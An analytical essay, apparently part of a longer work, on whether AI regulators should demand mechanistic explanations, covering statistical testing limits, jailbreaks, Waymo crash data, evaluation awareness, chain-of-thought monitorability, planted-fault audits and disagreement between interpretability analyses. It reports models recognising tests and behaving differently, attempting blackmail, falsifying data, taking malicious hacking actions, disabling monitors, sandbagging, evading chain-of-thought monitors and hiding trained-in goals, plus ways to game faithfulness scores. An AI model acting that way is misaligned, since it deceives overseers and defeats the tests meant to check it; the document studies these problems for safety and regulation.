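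Adversaries are harder to deal with. Suppose only 1 in 10 million possible requests gets the toy to explain bomb-making. A random test of 10,000 requests has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including one. But somebody who wants the instructions won't pick requests at random. Once one person finds a wording that works and posts it online, thousands of others can copy it, and the failure rate jumps although the network hasn't changed. Chatbots have remained vulnerable to such wordings, called *jailbreaks*, even after developers hired teams to look for them on a massive scale. A regulator can hire attackers too. It is useful to know how much effort a jailbreak took those particular people, but no formula converts that effort into a failure rate for the public.

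The limit also fails if a model can detect tests and behaves differently during them, because then even perfectly chosen test cases do not represent real use.

### How far a self-driving car must drive

Proving safety statistically can require a lot of testing even when there is no adversary. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND, 2016) calculates how much would be needed for self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car is no worse, its maker would have to drive it 275 million miles without a death, the distance at which 3/n equals that rate. This would take a fleet of 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

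A perfect record is too much to expect, so they also worked out what it would take to show that a car with some deaths on its record is better than human drivers:

| What the maker wants to show about deaths | Miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no deaths in testing | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The car's death rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
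| Rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 500 years |

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the rate for human drivers. The same fleet could cover that distance in two months. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not establish safety by test-driving alone before selling the cars. They recommended simulations, pilot schemes and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in, but warned that some uncertainty would remain even then.

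Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has nearly covered the shortest of these distances. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At the 2013 rate, about three people would have died in crashes over that distance, too few for a useful comparison. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026), a French news report, notes that Waymo still doesn't have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

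The evidence on injuries is much stronger. Waymo claims, from its own calculations, that its cars have had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that insurers fund, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million miles. For crashes of all kinds, the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

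This record is a good test of how far results carry over to new conditions. Waymo (2026) reported in June that its safety had held up as it expanded to airports and to Atlanta, where it had 86% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 5.4 million miles. It also reported no crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance, compared with about 1.2 expected for human drivers. That adds little, since an average driver would also have none about 30% of the time. According to Waymo, its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, and the cities it serves get no significant snow, so good results in Phoenix and Atlanta are weak evidence of how its cars would perform in a Minneapolis winter.

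The company has also changed its software over those years, and the 3/n limit strictly applies only to one unchanged system. A developer that replaces its model every few months never accumulates much evidence about any one version. Counting old miles towards a new version is reasonable if the changes are small, but that is an engineering judgement that can't be made from the statistics.

So outsiders have learned, without a mechanistic explanation of the networks inside these cars, a lot about how safely they drive. But they learned most of it by watching the cars carry passengers on public roads, and a regulator who must decide before the first sale has no such record.

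### Human approval instead

Stanovsky and colleagues want regulators to consider only what a system is for and to ignore its internals beyond the fact that it uses deep learning, so they don't call for developers to explain their networks. Where a malfunction would be too serious, as with medical devices or border control, a person would have to oversee the system and approve what it does, however well it scored on benchmarks. For lower-risk uses such as games and spam filters, a warning label like those on cigarettes would be enough.

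Their own argument may apply here too. A regulator who relies on human approval needs to know that people will catch the errors, and the usual test is to watch them on a sample of cases and assume they will do as well on others. The experiments so far are not encouraging. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did much worse with a deliberately biased model, although they were free to ignore it. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise the danger that overseers will become a "rubber stamp", but leave it to future research.

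The proposal could also do harm where a system already outperforms people. The paper lets regulators decide which uses are too dangerous. If they include driving, every driverless taxi would need a supervisor. Some companies would probably give up, and their passengers would go back to human drivers, who crash more often according to the IIHS's figures.

### Whether an explanation would supply the missing theory

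Supporters of an explanation mandate can accept most of what Stanovsky and colleagues say about tests and draw a different conclusion. They can argue that if tests need a theory and deep learning lacks one, developers should have to find it. This argument adds the premise that a mechanistic explanation would be the kind of theory that tests need.

Kästner and Crook defend a similar view. They accept that developers should test rigorously, but point out that there are usually far too many possible inputs to test them all. They therefore consider knowledge of how a network's parts work together a necessary complement to testing, because it lets people anticipate what the network will do in new situations. Their example is an airport weapons scanner with the same weakness as CLIP, the network that mistook an apple for a phone because of a paper label. A smuggler might be able to get a weapon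 past such a scanner with just a sticker that says "hairdryer".

The toy model shows why this is attractive. An engineer who could see that one unit detects the word "help" and triggers every refusal would know that the model would not refuse "provide instructions for building a bomb", because it doesn't contain that word. She would also know what to repair. Stanovsky and colleagues argue that when a drug or a car harms someone unexpectedly, scientists revise their theory, but deep learning has no theory to revise. Developers can retrain the toy model to refuse the bomb request, but without knowing the mechanism they can't easily tell whether they have removed the fault or only trained the model to refuse that sentence.

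Researchers have sometimes predicted new failures in this way. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), Carter and colleagues mapped what an image-recognition network responds to. They noticed that some of the features that counted towards "great white shark" looked like baseball stitching. When they pasted a baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, the network called it a great white shark. An ordinary test set would not have included that picture. They made the prediction from a map of features, without tracing a full circuit, and it helped that people could view the features as pictures.

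In language models, the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small correctly predicted that repeating the name "Mary" would cause more errors. The first serious attempt on a much larger model had mixed results. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. It examined how the model gets from knowing the right answer to giving the right letter, A, B, C or D, and left aside how the model knows the answer. That step can be difficult. When the models had to give the letter, a version with 7 billion weights scored 26%, barely better than guessing, while the large one scored 68%.

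The researchers traced the last stage of this process to 45 components, including 32 of the model's 5,120 attention heads. The most interesting heads attended to the letter beside the correct answer and copied it to the output. They seemed to select the letter using a signal that meant roughly "the Nth item in a list". The researchers could compress this signal to three numbers per head without making the heads perform any worse.

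If that explanation were complete, the labels shouldn't matter, so the researchers changed the format. Changing the punctuation between the answers or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed signal recovered only a third to a half of the loss, their measure of performance. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and these heads no longer seemed to contribute. The signal partly represented position in a list and partly the particular letters A to D. Anyone relying on the explanation before this check would have expected the heads to work the same way with any labels.

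That was in July 2023, on a model from 2022, and the methods have improved since. Later work on the circuit in GPT-2 small and its relatives gives some support to both sides. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) examined a larger version of GPT-2 on a task that seems quite different, in which the model reads a list of coloured objects and has to name the colour of one. About 78% of the attention heads involved were the same in both tasks. The model got only 49.6% of the colour questions right, and the researchers could see from the known circuit which part wasn't working. They adjusted four heads and accuracy rose to 93.7%. An account of one task therefore explained errors in another, though it didn't predict a new failure, because the researchers already knew that the model was failing.

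According to Wang, GPT-2 small finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated. That method should fail if both names are repeated, but Nainani and colleagues found in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) that the model still did surprisingly well, using the same heads. They then found a further mechanism that explained why. The list of parts was therefore right, but the simple description of what they do together predicted a failure that mostly didn't happen. Wang's own experiment had already given some evidence of this, since repeating "Mary" raised the error rate only to 23%, whereas a model that relied on repetition alone should have had to guess.

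The Jacobian lens experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is probably the best evidence, for recent models, that internal methods can expose untested behaviour. The model did not attempt blackmail in 180 ordinary runs, which by the 3/n rule excludes only rates above about 1.7%. But when the researchers suppressed its internal activity for words like "fake", it attempted blackmail in about 7% of runs. They found this without a full account of the mechanism, though they had to choose a scenario in which blackmail was possible, so the method extended a test that somebody had already thought of.

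Each of these successes was the discovery of a particular weakness. A crash test supports a broader conclusion, that the car will protect people in a range of crashes. A circuit could support a conclusion that broad only if nothing outside the circuit affected the behaviour. Kästner and Crook accept this when they ask for an account of how the whole network works. Nobody has such an account for a large language model, so under a mandate that took effect now, regulators would collect partial explanations, which couldn't justify excusing a developer from testing.

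Testers can still use a partial explanation to decide which inputs to try. After experimenting with different labels, Lieberum and colleagues suggested that the parts of the signal they hadn't explained would probably matter for odd inputs, such as a list labelled 1, 2, C, D. An examiner could quickly test the model on that list.

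## Whether tests can be trusted when a model can recognise them

A safety test is only useful if the product behaves the same way in use. The steel in a car crumples the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but some language models can now tell a test from ordinary use. A model that behaves better whenever it recognises a test can pass every test and still be dangerous, and running more tests won't help if it recognises those too. Supporters of requiring mechanistic explanations conclude that regulators need evidence from inside the model, which they expect to be much harder to fake.

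Amodei made a version of this argument in April 2025. He wrote that developers do look for dangerous tendencies by talking to their models, but that outward behaviour is "not reliable" for detecting deceit. He compared this method to asking people whether they are terrorists, since their answers may tell you something but you wouldn't depend on them. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably detect a tendency to lie or seek power, among many other faults. Orgad and colleagues go further, arguing that alignment depends on what a model is optimising for, so nobody can fully establish it without interpretability.

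In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that detected an official emissions test and reduced emissions during it. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the problem without reading the software, by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. European regulators later added road tests. Regulators can therefore respond to a product that detects tests by making the tests more realistic. But investigators could find the code and the people responsible because Volkswagen's engineers had written the cheating software, and there may be no such code to find if a network learns to behave differently in tests.

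### How often models recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The easiest way to look for it is to read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The two companies used different tests, so the levels aren't comparable.

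Li and colleagues, who include staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), measured the ability more directly. They collected 746 records of models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. A model's score is roughly the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their predecessors. However, the researchers had asked these models to look for tests, so the scores don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or how it behaves when it does.

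Some testers already refuse to rely on good results when a model may have recognised the test. Anthropic withheld the full results of three sets of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often written that the scenarios were tests. In those scenarios, the model could commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for a crime. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on the alignment of another leading model.

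OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo had three days to test Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra's chain of thought mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the setting that allows the most reasoning. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that, with so much evaluation awareness and so little time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

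### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model might recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study that compared how readily 25 models complied with requests when they seemed to be under observation and when they did not. The difference exceeded 1% in only five models. The paper also cites work which found that writing about being in a test had little effect on what models then did.

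Experiments that suppress this recognition are more worrying. In the Jacobian lens experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail only after researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. After a similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and follow harmful instructions, while other results changed little. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal methods detected awareness of being tested in about 29% of the audit scenarios, and that suppressing it increased cooperation with misuse but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

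It isn't clear what these increases mean for ordinary use. Anthropic suggests that Opus 4.6 may recognise suspicious requests partly by checking whether they are tests. If so, the model would run the same check when a real criminal approached it, and suppressing the check makes the model look worse than it is.

Even without any suppression, evaluation awareness can make a model look more dangerous than it is, since the model may misbehave because it thinks nothing is real. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered in its chain of thought that the setting might be simulated, and UK AISI doesn't yet know how much this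 influenced its behaviour. If Astra attacks only targets it has correctly identified as fake, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of danger. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

### Making tests look more like ordinary use

OpenAI tests models under conditions closer to ordinary use by replaying real work. It took 54,218 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool, cut each conversation off at a certain point, and had Astra write the next turn while another model simulated the responses of the computer systems involved. Astra's chain of thought showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these cases, far below the rate in Apollo's staged tests but above the 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

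OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 of Sol's. To check whether evaluation awareness explained the improvement, OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed signs of it, and Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. The simulation isn't perfect, though. A model asked to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the imitation were perfect.

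Discarding the tests that a model recognises need not weaken the evidence much. Suppose a chatbot handles all 10,000 test requests properly but recognises 4,000 of them as tests. By the 3/n formula, the remaining 6,000 still rule out a failure rate above 5 in 10,000, compared with 3 in 10,000 for the full set. But the 6,000 have to be a fair sample of real use, and they probably won't be if the requests that look most dangerous are also the easiest to recognise. Replaying ordinary work doesn't solve this, because serious cases, such as an opportunity for blackmail, rarely arise in it, so testers still have to stage them.

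The tester also has to know which tests the model recognised, which is harder if the model doesn't mention it.

### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Most of the figures so far count mentions of tests in models' chains of thought, and Li and colleagues treat such counts as a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they don't clearly behave as if they were unaware of being tested.

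On the day it released Astra, OpenAI announced that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that OpenAI's measure of this control rose from 16.1% to 60.9%. When OpenAI's researchers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected and sometimes completed simulated sabotage tasks unnoticed.

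OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from experiments in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It has seen no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text, and found that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. It can't yet explain the change, but it is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalise the model for the content of its chain of thought. Some of its own researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that warned of the general problem and described chain-of-thought monitoring as valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out.

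This makes the published rates of evaluation awareness hard to interpret. If the next model mentions tests in 10% of samples, the tests may have become more realistic, or the model may write less about them. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought, and it is investigating some that monitor internal activity. A measured decline in a method that developers rely on now is a better reason to want internal evidence than the general claim that models might lie, but it doesn't show that the internal methods work.

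### Who finds a planted fault

Researchers can check whether tests are reliable by planting a fault in a model and seeing who can find it. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit supposed errors in the programs that scored its answers. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong because, according to its training documents, the scoring programs rated such recipes more highly. They also trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

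According to Amodei, some of the successful teams used interpretability tools productively. But they could also search the training data and try to provoke the model into revealing the problem, so the result is clearer evidence for the value of deep access to a model than for any particular method of examining its internals. Four teams and one model are also too few for a general conclusion.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests, in copies of a model with 70 billion weights. They made 56 models by combining two ways of planting each behaviour with two ways of training the model to deny it. An AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each one 16 times with each set of tools, and could name ten suspicions at the end of each attempt.

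With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used another AI model to write many passages of text for the tested model to continue, and did not look inside the tested model. Tools that did look inside raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On models trained more thoroughly not to confess, adding these tools lowered the investigator's success rate by about 3.5 to 4 percentage points compared with conversation alone. One tool, meant to make a model's answers more honest, led to confessions of faults the models didn't have, and the investigator lost time following these false leads.

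Sparse autoencoders had one clear success, on a model that was sceptical of AI regulation. With them, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1, although it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that only prompt the model. The investigator also failed to use good evidence. When it examined a model that cheats on programming tests, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

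An experiment by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, is closer to the lender's situation. They trained 720 small language models to answer yes or no on the basis of ten facts, for example whether to buy a particular car. Each model followed a hidden rule that used between one and four of the facts. A third of the models learned to explain their rule truthfully, a third learned no explanation, and a third learned to give a false one. AI analysts saw ten decisions by a model and had to predict the rest. The table shows how often they were right, depending on what else they could see:

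| Extra evidence | Truthful models | Models with no explanation | Untruthful models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Relevance of each fact, from internal calculations | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

When a model was truthful, the analysts did best by asking it. When it wasn't, its explanation was slightly worse than having none, and an internal method helped. But that method only estimated how much each fact influenced the answer, so it is a post-hoc explanation, though one that requires access to the weights. The tools that researchers use to build mechanistic explanations gave no reliable benefit. The models had only about 2 billion weights and their rules were simple, so the results may not hold for larger models,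 though Zhong and colleagues find it worrying that the tools failed even in such easy conditions. Their results give a regulator a reason to demand *white-box access*, meaning access to a model's weights and internal activity, but hardly any reason to demand circuit diagrams.

Planted faults may also make questioning look better than it is. In audits of models with planted biases, *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a strong correlation (0.79) between how often a model mentioned its bias and how often an auditor without internal tools found it. A model that had learned on its own to deceive might not mention its fault at all. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a contest in which outside access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. But they note that training a model on one narrow fault changes a small and readable part of its internal activity,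 which may make planted faults easier for internal tools to find than natural ones.

### Nanda's objection

Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to believe that interpretability was the way to make powerful AI reliably safe. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he explained why he had changed his mind. He accepts that a sophisticated model could fake good behaviour. But he calls the usual conclusion, that we must therefore rely on interpretability, "an isolated demand for rigor", because people who draw it judge behavioural tests harshly and assume that internal methods have no flaws as serious.

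Nanda argues that interpretability tools make errors and that researchers have no known correct answers to check their findings against. He also thinks proving that something is absent is extremely hard. If a search finds no mechanism for deception, the researchers may have missed it, and he asks whether they would need to understand 90% of the model, or 99%, or 99.99%, to rule one out. One reader replied that anyone who understood 99.9% could run that part alone and leave out the rest. Another doubted that any explanation so far accounts for more than 20% to 50% of even the small part of a model it describes.

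Nanda is pessimistic mainly about systems far more intelligent than people, and he admits that research forecasts are unreliable. For the models that come before them, he recommends combining many imperfect checks, including internal ones. In a later talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he said his team had given up trying to understand models completely. He pointed to Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simply adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods. He also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he had become "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to a model's internal activity to detect one thing, such as whether the model is being tested, and it can warn them without explaining how the model works.

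Imperfect checks can add up to a good one if they fail independently. Suppose a regulator uses a behavioural test, a monitor that reads the chain of thought and an internal probe, and each misses 40% of deceptive models. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that all three miss the same model is

0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064

or about 6%. If they all miss the same models, the chance is still 40%, and the second and third checks have added nothing. False alarms add up too. If each check wrongly flags 10% of honest models and the errors are unrelated, about 27% of honest models will set off at least one alarm.

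So the case for adding internal checks depends largely on whether a model that fools the other checks will also fool these. One of Nanda's readers argued that it might not, because developers work hard to make a model's answers sound friendly but put much less of that pressure on its internal activity, which may therefore be a better guide to its aims. *AuditBench* gives a reason for doubt. Training models not to confess changed what they would admit in conversation, but internal tools also became less useful on those models, although nobody had trained them to resist the tools.

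Making a particular internal check a legal condition of sale could make this worse, because it would give every developer a reason to keep adjusting a model until the check stops detecting a fault. Those adjustments may remove the signal the check relies on and leave the fault in place.

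## Whether two auditors would reach the same explanation

When a lender reports how often its credit-scoring model is wrong, a regulator can ask somebody else to repeat the test. An explanation of how the model works internally needs a similar check. If a second analyst examined the same network with the same tools and reached an incompatible explanation, the regulator would have no obvious way to choose between the two. One argument against a mandate is that such conflicts would be very common. An explanation helps a regulator only if another competent analyst would reach a compatible one. Current methods don't ensure that, so under a mandate regulators would collect explanations that nobody can check.

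Researchers have already disagreed about how some very small networks work. The networks had learned tasks such as naming the single shuffle of five cards that has the same effect as two given shuffles in a row. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded from four lines of evidence that the networks turn each shuffle into a table of numbers and multiply the tables. A year later, Stander and colleagues studied the same task and concluded that the networks use families of related shuffles to narrow down the answer. Lan and colleagues point out that both papers passed peer review and seemed credible. A third team then found a structure that both papers had missed, and its account suggests that each was partly right.

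### One answer, 15,840 analyses

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried to measure how often such disagreements would arise if developers described circuits in the technical files that the EU's AI Act requires. The test case was the circuit GPT-2 small uses to choose between "Mary" and "John", probably the most studied circuit in any language model.

An analyst who looks for a circuit has to settle many details, and Mahale varied seven of them:

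- what effect the search program looks for
- what replaces the output of a part that the analyst switches off (zero, an average, or the output from another sentence)
- how to spoil the sentences
- how to score a circuit
- how high the score must be
- which version of the test sentences to use
- which random sample of them to draw

Every option came from published work, so a competent analyst could defend any combination. One of the seven search options crashed every time because of a bug in the published software, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 each produced a circuit that met the pass mark, and 8,279 produced none that did.

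A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a developer might file, giving the layers where the circuit mainly lay (early, middle or late) and how widely it spread across the model's parts. Mahale didn't use a language model to write the statements, because its inconsistency would have been mixed up with the circuits' inconsistency.

The program produced nine different statements. The most common, with 41.1% of the total, placed the behaviour mainly in the early layers and spread it over many parts. The next, with 28.5%, placed it in a few parts of the late layers. Two analysts who each picked a working combination at random would have filed different statements 73.2% of the time. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

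### The flip rate and the pass mark

Mahale calls that 73.2% the *flip rate*, the chance that two different analyses lead to different statements. If N analyses produce several statements, and n of them produce a given one, the flip rate is

F = 1 − (sum of n(n − 1) over all the statements) ÷ N(N − 1)

Suppose ten analysts examine the loan scorer. Five report that it decides mainly in the early layers, three say the late layers and two say the middle. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of analysts, and the two analysts agree in 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of them. The flip rate, which is the share of pairs that disagree, is therefore 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69.

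Mahale also proposes a pass mark, the *filability criterion*. A developer may file a statement only if the share of analyses supporting the most common statement is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement the regulator will tolerate. In the invented example, a tolerance of 20% would require eight of the ten analysts to agree, but the largest share is 0.5, so the explanation fails. For GPT-2 small, the largest share was 0.41, which is below all three thresholds Mahale had set in advance (0.95, 0.90 and 0.80).

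Even 0.80 is a fairly lenient standard. If eight of ten analysts file the same statement and the other two differ from them and from each other, a random pair will still disagree 38% of the time.

Vaguer statements did somewhat better but still failed. The vaguest one Mahale tried, meant for a person affected by a decision, had only two possible versions. Its version differed in 39.5% of pairs, and the more common version appeared 73% of the time.

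### How much the study shows

This is one author's study of one small model doing one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper came out in August 2026. Mahale fixed the analysis plan before running the main experiment, so the headline figure is less likely to reflect a convenient choice of method.

The size of the circuits explains much of the disagreement. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate for circuits found by the search programs fell to about 27%. The rate for random sets of connections, also compared at equal size, was 42%, so the searches were detecting something real.

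No careful analyst would file some of the 7,561 circuits. A third of them had only ten of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits got about 51% of the sentences right. Another 36% had 5,000 or 10,000 connections. These all produced the same statement, but so did random sets of that size, because sets that large touch every part of the model. Their agreement lowers the average disagreement rate to 27%. For each size from 10 to 2,000 connections, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed, so removing the least plausible circuits wouldn't eliminate the disagreement.

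Mahale says that the two most common statements contradict each other, and they do as descriptions of where the behaviour mainly happens. But in the account that Wang and colleagues gave, early heads detect the repeated name and late heads copy the other one. An analyst with a tiny circuit may have found only the last step, and one with a huge circuit may have counted many early components. Both would be partly right, but a regulator who received only one statement wouldn't know that it was incomplete.

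A more serious objection is that different circuits might be doing the same thing. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the inputs to a single task and found different-looking circuits that carried out the same computation. If this is also true of Mahale's circuits, the analysts would disagree only about which of several equivalent circuits to report. Mahale compared which sentences each circuit got right and found that pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of sentences, hardly more than unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would. That is evidence against the objection, but right-or-wrong answers are a crude measure of what a circuit does, especially when the smallest circuits fail on half the sentences.

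Mahale didn't apply the same analysis to behavioural tests, which also depend on analysts' choices. For instance, GPT-2 small's own score on this task changes by about 20 percentage points depending on the measure. A fair comparison would also need a flip rate for test reports.

### Whether a single right explanation exists

Auditors might disagree because their tools are poor, in which case better tools would help them agree. But there may also be several correct explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for multiple correct explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. They trained one network, with two middle layers of three units each, to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on.

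A network can detect that exactly one of two inputs is on in more than one way. It could check that at least one is on and that they aren't both on, or it could check whether the first is on without the second, or the second without the first. A search of every possible circuit in one network found 85 that did the task perfectly on their own. The units in each circuit could be read as logical steps in an average of 536 ways. That gives more than 45,000 explanations, all valid by the field's usual criteria, though most are incompatible with one another.

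The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' middle layers grew from two units to five, and no network had only one. The number fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Preferring the simplest circuit didn't single out one explanation either.

Méloux and colleagues accept that these toy models are very different from language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why it would. They also ask whether having more than one explanation matters. Physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and engineers can use either.

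That seems a good enough answer for XOR, since it has only four possible inputs and every valid explanation gets all four right. The loan scorer has far too many possible applications to test them all. Two circuits could match it on every application tested and still differ on the rest, which are the cases a regulator most wants explained.

### Scores that depend on the method

The faithfulness scores a regulator might use to choose between two rival explanations also depend on the analyst's choices, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024). They listed the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same.

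They then retested the GPT-2 circuit that had recovered 87% of the model's performance. It scored above 100% or below 0% under other reasonable methods. A score above 100% means that the circuit gives the right name a larger lead over the wrong one than the whole model does, and a negative score means that it rates the wrong name as more likely. They think that switching off individual connections instead of whole heads best fits the original hypothesis, and when they did this, the median score was well over 100%.

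The order of the arithmetic also affects the score. Suppose the whole model scores the right name 4 points above the wrong one in one sentence and 1 point above it in another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 2. An analyst who averages the margins first gets 2.5 ÷ 2.5, or 100%, while one who works out a percentage for each sentence gets 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Averages also hide how poorly the circuit matches the model on particular sentences, some of which had scores in the tens of thousands of per cent.

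Miller and colleagues also examined tiny models that a program had compiled from known instructions, so the mechanism was already known. Even there, the correct circuit depended on the method. One connection carried only information about each word's position, which is the same in every input. Replacing its signal with zeros removes that information, so the connection must be in the circuit. But substituting the signal from another input changes nothing, so the connection can be left out. Miller and colleagues conclude that the two methods measure different things, since the first includes whatever the model needs to do the task at all and the second includes only what varies from one input to the next.

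Developers could also inflate a score deliberately. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023), Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues studied post-hoc explanations that highlight the words behind a model's decision. One common score measures how much the model's confidence drops when someone deletes the highlighted words. If a model is 70% confident that a film review is positive, but only 40% confident without those words, the score is 0.3.

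A program can recognise a review with words missing because it looks odd. The researchers wrapped the model in a second program that passed ordinary reviews through unchanged but returned near-zero confidence when the highlighted words had been removed. This raised the average score for one highlighting method from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews stayed the same. With this trick, randomly chosen words scored 0.65, better than any method in the comparison scored without it.

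Hsia and colleagues didn't test circuits. But testing a circuit also puts the network into a state that rarely occurs in use, so a developer might be able to train the network to respond well in that state. A less sophisticated developer could run a thousand combinations of settings and submit the most reassuring result.

### Standardising the method

The obvious remedy for disagreement between auditors is for a regulator to prescribe one method. Car regulators do this when they specify the dummy, barrier and speed for a crash test, even though 35 mph is not the only correct speed.

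Prescribing one detail of the method wouldn't be enough. In Mahale's study, the choice of scoring method affected the statements most, but fixing it only lowered the flip rate from 73.2% to 59.4%. Fixing any of the other six choices lowered it by no more than about three points. A regulator could also easily prescribe the wrong detail. The choices of how to switch parts off and how to spoil the sentences had the most influence on the size of the circuits, but little influence on the content of the statements.

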